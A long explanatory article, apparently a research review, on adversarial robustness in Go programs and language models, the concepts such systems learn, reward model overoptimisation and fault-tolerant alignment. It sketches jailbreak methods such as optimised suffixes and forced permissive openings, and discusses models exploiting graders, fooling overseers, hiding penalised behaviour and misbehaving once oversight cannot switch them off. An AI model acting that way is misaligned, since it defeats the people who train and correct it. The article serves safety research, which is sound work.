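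The best evidence that dedicated defence makes models more robust comes from comparing different kinds of harm within a single model, because its capability is the same throughout. Companies have worked hardest on biological weapons. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. FAR AI's tests suggest a similar pattern. Its expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. Random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models in the July comparison.

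Layers of defence work because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose refusal training fails against 5% of attacks and a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. If the failures were unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks would succeed. In practice they can be related. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker might use a language or code that a capable model can process but a weaker classifier cannot. The model's greater ability then helps the attacker. Open models gain the least from layers, since anyone who runs one can remove the filters and train away the refusals.

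Gleave's prediction has held up in its strict sense, because more than two years later attackers still find jailbreaks in the best-defended models. But the comparison with Go gave little indication of how difficult companies could make jailbreaks to find. They did this largely by adding protection around the model, whereas a Go program playing alone has no such protection. The tests do not show how much harder the model itself has become to fool.

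## Whether the failures show concepts unlike human ones

Many people take these failures as evidence that the systems do not share our concepts. The argument has four steps:

1. The system does very well on ordinary inputs.
2. On some chosen inputs, it fails where a novice would not.
3. A system that relied on the novice's concept would not have failed there.
4. So the system relies on something other than the novice's concept.

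The conclusion is about a single concept, such as the safety of a group of stones or the harmfulness of a request. It would take evidence about many concepts to show that capable systems' concepts differ from ours in general, as some people infer.

The third step is the easiest to doubt, because people often fail to act on concepts they have. A driver who runs a red light usually knows what red lights mean. The step therefore holds only if the system misjudged the input, rather than judging it correctly and then failing to act on that judgment.

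### The argument applied to Go

Strong Go programs must have a good way of judging which groups are safe, because they couldn't beat professionals on average without one. Wu told Scientific American that these programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

The second step is nearly as well supported. *Human games* reports that a novice beat the adversary, and any amateur can count a ring's liberties. Wang and colleagues describe the failures as quite different from human mistakes.

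The third step also holds up fairly well, because KataGo misjudged the position. Its value head estimated its winning chances at above 99%, and its moves followed from that mistake. Some doubt remains because the network's inputs mark every group with three or fewer liberties, so part of the network may have carried the right information even though it never reached the value head.

Human players often misjudge groups by KataGo's standards, but nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a safe group. They know what makes a group safe but cannot read far enough ahead to apply it. More thinking usually helps with that kind of mistake, but KataGo still chose a losing move in all five of the hardest test positions after a billion search visits. A person also stops misjudging rings after one explanation, whereas KataGo trained on them for more than a year and still lost to new ones.

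Tseng and colleagues conclude in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that the programs fail to represent a shape amateurs easily learn. This claim is slightly stronger than the games support, but the games do show that the programs lack a rule that works for all rings.

In the nine-round experiment, the network kept beating all the earlier adversaries, perhaps because its training data still included games against them, but it could not apply what it had learned to the next kind of ring. This suggests a failure to generalize rather than the forgetting that a commenter on the forum LessWrong had imagined in 2023, in which a network learns to defend against rings in one corner, loses to a ring in another, and forgets the first defense while learning the second.

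The usual explanation for the error is that the training data contained few rings. This is compatible with the argument's conclusion, because a network that learned a faulty rule from few examples still relies on that rule. But the explanation makes the difference from people seem less deep, since nobody has tested people who, like KataGo, learned Go only from results.

### The argument applied to language models

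Language models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but this is weak evidence that they have a concept of harm, because a crude rule that reacted to alarming words would refuse many of those requests too. Leading models can also identify which requests are harmful when asked, which is stronger evidence.

Whether the second step holds depends on the jailbreak. A string of gibberish would not persuade a person to help with a crime, but fraudsters regularly persuade people with false claims of authority. A model that accepts such a claim may be wrong about who is asking rather than about what is harmful. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to put people in the model's position, with no memory of earlier conversations and no way to check who is writing.

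The third step often fails, because a model that recognises a request as harmful will refuse it only if training has connected that recognition to a refusal, and the connection may be shallow. Refusal training teaches a model to open its reply with a refusal after certain requests. If it changes little beyond those first words, then once an attacker gets the model past them, it will continue whatever reply it has begun, as it learned to do in pretraining.

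Several results fit this explanation. GCG searches only for a suffix that makes the model start its reply by agreeing, and the first token is the hardest part. One of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a permissive opening into the model's reply. In some jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, the signals for harm and refusal both became strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer, but it kept writing.

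Shallow training does not fully explain the jailbreaks. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeing opening for the model's reply themselves, the majority of jailbreaks for most suffixes still failed unless the suffix could reach the template tokens. But if shallow training is a large part of the explanation, a successful jailbreak mainly shows that the link between harm and refusal is weak, and provides little evidence about how the model represents harm.

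### The dispute over natural abstractions

People and machines might arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

The first is that a short summary of most physical systems contains everything about them that matters far away. A box of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but collisions soon scramble the details of their motion, and what lasts is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. If X is the detailed state of one system, Y is the state of a distant one, and S is the summary of X, then

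P( X, Y | S ) = P( X | S ) · P( Y | S )

In other words, once we know S, the other details of X give us no more information about Y. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many kinds of learning system will converge on approximately the same concepts. Wentworth argued that if all this is true, aligning AI becomes much simpler, because machines will reliably learn the concepts that people care about. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research programme, proves several of its theoretical results but criticises its methods and progress.

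Liberties look like a good candidate for a natural concept. A group of stones can take a vast number of shapes, but its number of liberties usually matters most in a race to capture it. The February 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* therefore counts the cyclic attack as "a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis". Its author had been certain that strong programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly, because they are among the most basic of Go's few concepts.

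According to the post, the damage also depends on how many errors there are. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The results of later experiments fall between these two cases. New adversaries kept winning, but nearly all of those that won reliably against deep search used rings.

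In the comments on the post, one reader considered KataGo strong evidence against a strict form of the hypothesis. In this form, learning systems should be drawn to natural concepts but not to slightly corrupted copies of them. KataGo seems to have learned such a copy, which matches the real concept almost everywhere in normal play.

Wu replied that two simple rules, counting distinct liberties and keeping a running sum, fit ordinary games almost equally well, so a slight bias in how networks learn could determine which one they use. This also weakens the strict hypothesis, because simplicity alone does not narrow the options to one concept.

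Others in the discussion were more favourable to the hypothesis. One suggested that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that methods for making networks robust would bring it closer. Another had the opposite intuition from the post and saw the attack itself as a natural abstraction that describes KataGo's errors. This view has some merit, because people can explain the attack in terms of surrounded groups and capturing races. A program with wholly alien concepts might instead have lost to scattered moves that people couldn't describe.

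The attack is stronger evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis than against Wentworth's. Wentworth claimed only that learning systems converge on *approximately* the same concepts, and a rule that works in more than 99.9% of games is a close approximation. Go is also an odd test of a hypothesis about the physical world. Wentworth's argument relies on noise to remove detail between distant systems, but a Go board has no noise, and one stone in a corner can decide a ladder that starts on the other side of the board.

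Wu tested three independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them misjudged rings just as badly. This is evidence that similar networks trained in similar ways will learn similar things. But the programs made the same mistake, so agreement between them is not enough to show that they share a human concept.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Attacks are a biased sample of what a system has learned, because researchers keep only the inputs that make it fail. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) instead examined whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game.

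They defined a concept as any function that gives a number for each chess position. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote more than a hundred such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept's value from the network's activations z at one layer:

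probe(z) = w · z + b

They adjusted only the weights w and the constant b. For most concepts, they fitted the probe to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. Such a simple formula can compute little by itself, so an accurate probe suggests that the network has already done most of the calculation. As a check, they tried the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

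The probes worked well for many concepts, including whether a player is in check and whether the opponent threatens to checkmate on the next move. For many of these concepts, accuracy rose steeply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position using only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the weight on each kind of piece was close to the value chess players traditionally give it.

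These results count against the idea that everything a self-taught system learns is alien, but they have limits. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely. The team also searched for patterns automatically, without naming any concept in advance, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

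Another limit, more important for the comparison with Go, is that the test positions came from ordinary human games, so the probes measured average-case agreement. Suppose researchers tested a KataGo probe for safe groups on 30,000 positions, each from a different game. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so at most about 30 of those games would contain one. A probe that got every ring wrong could still score 99.9%. A high score therefore would not show whether KataGo had learned the human concept or an approximate one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to fit the probe to ordinary positions and then test it on rings.

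McGrath and colleagues also compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting points. In one opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of the runs gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave the other reply 89–93%. When the evidence barely favours either option, chance can determine which one a network prefers. Separately trained Go programs, however, all made the same mistake with rings, which suggests a shared bias rather than chance.

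### New concepts that grandmasters could learn

A system may also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such concepts and teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had considered. They searched for the simplest v, the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, that satisfied

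v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and worse lines. If the direction generalises, it should represent something that AlphaZero's plans aim to increase. The team also reversed the inequality to find things that its plans avoid.

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and kept the concept only if this version then played better in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did.

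Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on 3 or 4 concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
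| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Nobody took the second test without studying first, and with so few puzzles, differences in difficulty between the tests could explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

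In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn has moved. Strong players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster missed the combination.

A concept can therefore be unlike human ones either because people have not learned it yet or because they cannot learn it. Some of AlphaZero's concepts are of the first kind, as a new opening idea would be. The faint textures in the image experiments are of the second kind, because people cannot see them. The AlphaZero study cannot show what share of the program's concepts is of each kind, because its method kept only those that were easy to teach to another network.

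### Contradictions that a novice can spot

Human experts cannot easily mark the answers of a system that is better than they are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoid the problem by looking for answers that contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. More generally, if some inputs stand in a relation P that forces their true answers into a relation Q, the model's answers must satisfy Q as well:

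P( x₁, x₂, … ) ⇒ Q( f(x₁), f(x₂), … )

When they do not, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays chess far better than any human. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Ignoring draws, a 0.5 difference in score means a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. Each test compared two positions that should have the same score.

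| Change to the position | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

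As with the attacks, deliberate search found more failures than random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues' algorithm, which repeatedly altered the most inconsistent positions, found up to nine times as many. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The researchers found similar contradictions in language models of the time. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse from one year to the next. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record.

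A novice knows that rotating a position without pawns doesn't change its value, so these failures resemble the second step of the argument. But the study didn't compare Leela with human players, and a grandmaster who saw the same position rotated a month later might also judge it differently. The grandmaster would notice the contradiction if both boards were side by side, whereas Leela scores each board separately without comparing them. The failures may therefore occur because Leela lacks a consistency check, rather than because it has a strange concept of what makes a position good.

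### Real patterns and artefacts

Go and chess programs fail on positions that people can describe. In image recognition, some of the patterns involved in failures may be beyond human perception. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

Buckner starts from a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed about learning from experience. Every emerald people have examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people examine them before some future date and blue otherwise. These emeralds are also all grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that emeralds examined after that date will be blue. Nobody expects this, but it is hard to say why "green" is a legitimate basis for prediction and "grue" is not.

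The puzzle becomes a practical problem with neural networks. Non-robust features help a network label new photographs, but people cannot recognise them and so cannot use intuition to decide which to trust.

According to Buckner, some of the features may be real properties of the world that only a system with different perception can detect, while others may be artefacts of the way a system processes its data. A lens flare is an artefact of the camera, but it is still useful for predicting a bright light near the edge of the scene. Usefulness alone therefore does not show that a feature is real, so Buckner calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces.

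Explanations of adversarial images fall on both sides of this distinction. If Gorton and Lewis are right that attacks exploit interference between features stored in the same layer, the strange patterns in the attacked images are largely artefacts. Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when systems learn without labels, which also suggests that many of these features are products of a training method. However, networks of different designs often learn the same features, which would be surprising if each feature were a quirk of one design. Shared training methods could explain some of that agreement, as they may for the Go programs.

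Goodman's puzzle also applies to the two ways of counting liberties. Like "green" and "grue", they give the same answer in nearly all the training examples and differ in cases that are rare there. But people can understand both rules and immediately tell which is wrong, so the Go error does not involve an inscrutable feature.

### What nobody has tried on people

Researchers attack people and machines very differently. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against a version of KataGo that could not learn from them. At eight one-hour games a day, a person would need more than 340 years to play that many, and would notice the attack long before the end.

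A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* made a similar point about the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If someone found a winning trick by querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable whether they had really beaten him. Nobody knows how many such tricks would work on people, because nobody can return a person to the same state after each failed attempt.

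This objection undermines the claim that people are more robust than machines overall. It weakens the argument about rings much less, because amateurs judge rings correctly even if other things might fool them.

Most of the evidence about people comes from vision. Images altered to fool networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points, even when people have unlimited time to look. But researchers made those images using networks as stand-ins for human vision. A search against a person's own visual system might find images with a much stronger effect.

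Ordinary optical illusions produce large and reliable errors in people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads that point outwards and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. That person has the concept of length and knows the lines are equal, but neither changes what they see. A language model that registers that a request is harmful and complies anyway may be in a roughly similar position.

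### Which reading fits each failure

The evidence supports a different reading for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Best-supported reading | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo and rings | Approximate concept | Nobody has found the faulty rule inside the network |
| Language models and optimised suffixes | Bypassed concept | The internal evidence comes from small models |
| Language models and role-play | Bypassed concept | The harm signal may only track the subject of the text |
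| Language models and requests disguised as code | Approximate concept | The evidence comes from one model |
| Image classifiers and faint alterations | Non-human feature | Some features may be artefacts or bugs |

The conclusion about Go is the best supported of those about game programs and language models, because the evidence from matched boards, retraining and human play agrees. This evidence supports the view that the programs' concept of rings, and perhaps of large groups in general, is unlike the human one. The same view does not extend to everything the programs have learned about Go, since they could not play so well if most of their evaluations were wrong.

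For suffixes, the argument fails at its third step, because a suffix cannot change what the model has already computed about harm in the request. A non-human feature could still help the suffix draw the model's attention. That would make the trigger alien to people without making the model's concept of harm alien.

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that these systems use patterns people do not use, but they are also the simplest of the systems. The image results are weak evidence about the concepts of more capable systems until someone repeats Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment with text or Go positions.

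## What the failures imply for aligning stronger AI

People who jailbreak a chatbot or trap KataGo are attacking a finished system, and its developers can respond with filters, account bans or more training. A second problem can arise during training, without any attacker. Developers often train a model to produce outputs that another system, the grader, scores highly. If the grader has weaknesses like KataGo's, the model may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task well.

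FAR AI's research agenda, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, sets out this second worry. It distinguishes the main system, which developers want to align, from the helper systems used to train or check it. FAR AI is more concerned about vulnerable helpers than about a vulnerable main system. A main system with good aims may do little harm when someone tricks it, but a faulty helper can give it bad aims.

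The agenda rates the risk as high when developers train the main system to raise the helper's score. The risk is lower when the main system only copies human demonstrations, or when the helper only audits a finished system. Even an audit can become a target, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again rather than discarding the model. Each new attempt gives the model another chance to pass by luck or by deception.

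### A grader that is almost always right

Suppose a grader is wrong about one output in 10,000, and always gives that output too high a score. A test on random outputs would find it 99.99% accurate. Now suppose a developer generates n independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If a mistaken score always beats an honest one, the developer will keep an error whenever the n outputs include at least one:

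P(error) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the best-scored one is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but a longer search is more likely to find one of its rare errors. A grader with a tenth as many errors would let the developer search through only ten times as many outputs at the same risk.

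Reinforcement learning changes the model after each batch instead of only picking from a list, so when the grader rewards an error, similar outputs become more common. This can make the problem worse than the table suggests. However, training cannot reward an error that the model never produces.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that errors outscore honest work. Ordinary noise does much less damage. Suppose each score is the sum of an output's true quality X and some unrelated noise Z, both following a bell curve with an average of zero. The expected quality of an output that scores s is then

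E[ X | score = s ] = s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If the noise in a grader's scores varies as much as the quality of the work does, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2. The score overstates the quality, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Optimisation makes the work worse only if the grader makes large errors on the kinds of output that the search finds.

### What happens when a model optimises a learned reward

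Graders do make such errors. The usual grader for a language model is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises a reward model's score too hard. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and other reward models, most of them far smaller, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against those reward models and used the original one to judge how good the answers really were.

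The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the reward model under attack gave higher and higher scores. When the team simply kept the best-scored of n answers, the true score followed

R(d) = d ( α − β d )

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage.

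Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and the optimised model will write longer and longer answers. KataGo's mistake with rings is similar, since in both cases a rule that works on ordinary inputs fails on those a search finds. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

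Some newer methods have no separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. With GPT-4's preferences used as the measure of true quality, the results fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. Removing the reward model therefore does not by itself prevent its errors, because the language model can learn the same errors directly from people's choices.

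### Whether fresh feedback is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that graders have such errors but doubts that they matter much. He debated this with Adam Gleave in 2023, first in comments on FAR AI's agenda and then in comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues about the Go attacks.

Greenblatt's argument depends on developers continuing to collect feedback. When a model finds an exploit, people reviewing its outputs see the exploit and mark it down, the next version of the grader learns from this, and training continues. The grader only has to be right about the outputs that the current model tends to produce, not about every possible output. A weak grader then mainly means that the developer needs more feedback, and Greenblatt thought that larger models were already learning more from each piece of feedback. The failures would also be fairly harmless, because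 the model would do poor work, people would notice, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix it.

Gleave agreed with much of this. If people can judge the outputs, the worst likely result is a model that moves from one exploit to the next, which is useless but probably not dangerous. Gleave's first objection was that the amount of feedback needed might grow exponentially. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of an answer can combine to fool a grader. If the grader learns how to treat each feature separately, about ten corrections may be enough. If every combination needs its own correction, ten features require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corrections, and twenty require more than a million. The retraining results in Go look more like the second case, since defended programs kept losing to new kinds of ring.

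Gleave also expected future training to need more feedback than current training. Today's feedback may mostly bring out abilities that a model already gained from human text. Teaching a model to do something better than any human would take much longer. Collecting fresh human judgements throughout would be too slow, so developers would rely on the grader for longer stretches.

The other main objection was that feedback corrects nothing if people cannot tell good work from bad. In an early experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without holding it. For work too complex for people to judge, developers hope to use AI helpers that check parts of it or debate its merits. A weakness in such a helper could go uncorrected, because people could not reliably check its judgements. Greenblatt assumes that the AI does not fool the people giving feedback,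 and calls that risk a separate problem. Gleave suggested that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs, which should be easier than judging them correctly, though nobody can yet detect such inputs reliably.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) bears on the argument about cost, because it tests four rounds of the process that Greenblatt describes. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions, a larger reward model standing in for people compared the answers, and a new grader learned from the comparisons. The gap between the grader's scores and the larger reward model's scores narrowed from round to round, and it narrowed most when the grader learned from the feedback of every round so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

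So fresh feedback helps, as Greenblatt said, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same amount of optimisation into k rounds with a new grader in each, the true score should rise by

β d log k

Going from one round to ten would then help as much as going from ten to a hundred. This prediction assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail once the rounds are short enough.

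Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

gain ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

When the amount of feedback limits the gain, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The team tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a simulated judge. For their smallest grader, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, and under that formula the same doubling would require only a million comparisons.

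This supports Gleave less directly than it seems to. The limit would apply even if the grader ranked every compared answer perfectly, because the original model rarely gives excellent answers. Exploits alone therefore do not explain the limit. Aouad and colleagues also fixed in advance which answers the grader would compare, whereas Greenblatt's argument depends on collecting feedback on new outputs as the model changes. That study leaves this case to future work.

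Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about the lasting effects of rewarding a model's mistakes. Gleave's central fear was that training might strengthen some part of the model that works against people's interests. When developers later discover and penalise the behaviour, training may remove that part or may teach it to hide better. Greenblatt saw no reason why learning a series of exploits, and then having them trained away, should change a model's aims so deeply. None of these experiments tested this, because they measured the quality of the models' answers and not the models' aims.

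### Designs that tolerate faulty graders

Gleave thinks it may be impossible to make AI systems fully robust, and he prefers ways of aligning them that don't require full robustness. In its agenda, FAR AI calls this fault-tolerant alignment and compares it to computer security. Programmers try to fix a program's bugs, but they also limit what the program is allowed to do, so that the bugs they miss cause less damage.

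Developers can keep the main system away from the helpers that check it. If they use a tool only for auditing, the main system should not be able to query it, and the results should not affect training. Developers can also use several different kinds of check, so that a dangerous model would have to pass every one to escape detection. If five checks each missed a tenth of dangerous models, and their failures were unrelated, only one such model in 100,000 would pass them all. But adversarial inputs often transfer between systems, so the real share could be much higher. Checks that work in very different ways, such as testing a model's behaviour and inspecting its activations, are less likely to fail together.

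Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. Training a model to imitate people gives it little reward for fooling a grader, but the model cannot do much better than the people it imitates. Developers could start with such a model and optimise it only a little against a grader, stopping before the true score starts to fall. Knowing when to stop is difficult because nobody can see the true score outside an experiment.

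Gleave also proposes returning the model to its earlier state after each stretch of training. Developers would collect feedback, correct the grader and train the model again from that earlier state, so the final model would keep only what it learned from a grader that had already withstood the model's attempts to exploit it. Wolf and colleagues tried something close to this and found that restarting from the original model in every round was most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's model, it did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. They attributed this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which is a less worrying explanation than hidden aims.

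### Agents that do not aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to a common picture of an aligned AI, in which the AI searches for plans that a grader rates highly. For example, developers who want an AI to make diamonds might design it to search for the plan that a grader predicts will produce the most diamonds. The AI then has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader, and it is more likely to find one the more plans it considers. Turner points out that the same problem arises with goals as simple as planting flowers, and concludes that the design is at fault, not the difficulty of the goal.

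Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever their mother would rate as working hard and behaving well with a child who simply wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the first child grows cleverer, they notice ways to win a high rating without working hard, which the second child has no reason to use. The second child can still rate a few plans and choose the one that seems best, as people do every day, without making a high rating their goal.

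On this view, a grader does not need to withstand a superintelligent attacker, because a well-designed AI would not attack it. Turner's objection applies to how an AI makes decisions after training, not to using a grader during training to give the AI good values.

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, replied that this only moves the difficulty. Suppose that during training the AI shows a camera a picture of diamonds, and an overseer mistakes it for real diamonds and rewards the AI. The AI may come to value pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them as hard as the first child pursues ratings. The developers have to catch the overseer's mistake whichever kind of AI they want to build.

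Turner answered that values can be imperfect and still work. A person's love for a parent may waver without turning into something else, but one absurdly overrated plan is enough to ruin an AI that maximises ratings. Shah sees a big difference between a slightly weak value and one aimed at the wrong thing. Shah also thinks a grader only has to be good enough to resist the particular AI it grades.

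An AI with sound values can also have trouble applying its own concepts. In another of Shah's examples, a diamond-making AI finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones, and it then has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Another critic noted that the AI itself decides which ideas are tricks to avoid, so it might see something as a clever solution that its developers would call an exploit.

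Turner's distinction weakens the simplest version of the grader argument, in which a powerful AI is certain to find any error. That is true of an AI that searches every possible plan for the one rated highest. In training, an error does harm only if the model happens to produce an output that triggers it. But Gao and colleagues found damaging errors with only modest searches, so developers cannot assume that models won't find them in training.

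### Goals that match only during training

Shah's AI has learned an approximate concept of a diamond that matches the human concept in most of training. An AI's goal could also be approximate, and could diverge from the intended goal when the AI's work changes, even without an attacker. For example, an AI that writes research reports might be rewarded when reviewers find its conclusions correct. It could learn to report what is true, or to report what reviewers will accept. The two goals lead to the same reports and rewards on questions the reviewers can check properly, but they can lead to different reports on questions that are too hard for the reviewers.

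The two ways of counting a group's liberties agree on nearly every position a Go program meets in training. An error that seldom shows there can evidently survive in a system that outperforms every human. However, KataGo was wrong about a fact, whether its stones were safe, and it kept trying to win. An AI with a slightly wrong goal could instead understand its situation perfectly and work skilfully towards something nobody wanted. FAR AI concedes in its agenda that most known adversarial failures look like incompetence, and that incompetent systems are unlikely to be a grave danger.

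Failure under attack is also weak evidence about what happens without an attacker. An attack shows that bad inputs exist and that someone can reach them, but says little about how often they occur. If a system handles N inputs, a share q of them are of the bad kind, and the system fails on a share f of those, the expected number of failures is

N · q · f

Wu estimated that KataGo's error with rings would matter in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, but the adversary won nearly every game by triggering it.

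Even a small q can be a problem. A system that answers a billion requests a day will receive a one-in-a-billion input about once a day. The value of q can also rise when a system starts doing a new kind of work, as with the research reports. And in training against a grader, the optimisation has the same effect as an attacker, so the grader's failures under attack are directly relevant.

How much a failure matters depends on its consequences, so a system can have many errors and still be safe if none of them leads to a catastrophe. In an example from FAR AI's agenda, a self-driving car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. A flaw in its grader also gives it 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone who put up the stickers could waste the passengers' time, but the flaw doesn't reward the car for crashing.

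### Training for the worst case

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, has proposed that a model should do well on average and never do anything unacceptable, even on the worst input. Under this standard, the model may sometimes give a poor answer, but it must never help disable its own oversight. The simplest way to pursue this is ordinary adversarial training, with a person or another AI as the adversary.

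Adversarial training fails for inputs that the adversary cannot produce. Suppose a model would behave well until it saw proof that its developers could no longer switch it off. Nobody can show it genuine proof during training, and a capable model might recognise a fake. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave only after seeing the factors of a particular number too large for its developers to factor, and no amount of ordinary testing would reveal this.

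Christiano's solution is to relax the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe a kind of input instead of producing one. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, developed this idea under the name relaxed adversarial training. An overseer examines the model and estimates how likely it is to behave unacceptably on an input of the kind described. Training then reduces

P( unacceptable behaviour | input fits the description ) × P( input fits the description )

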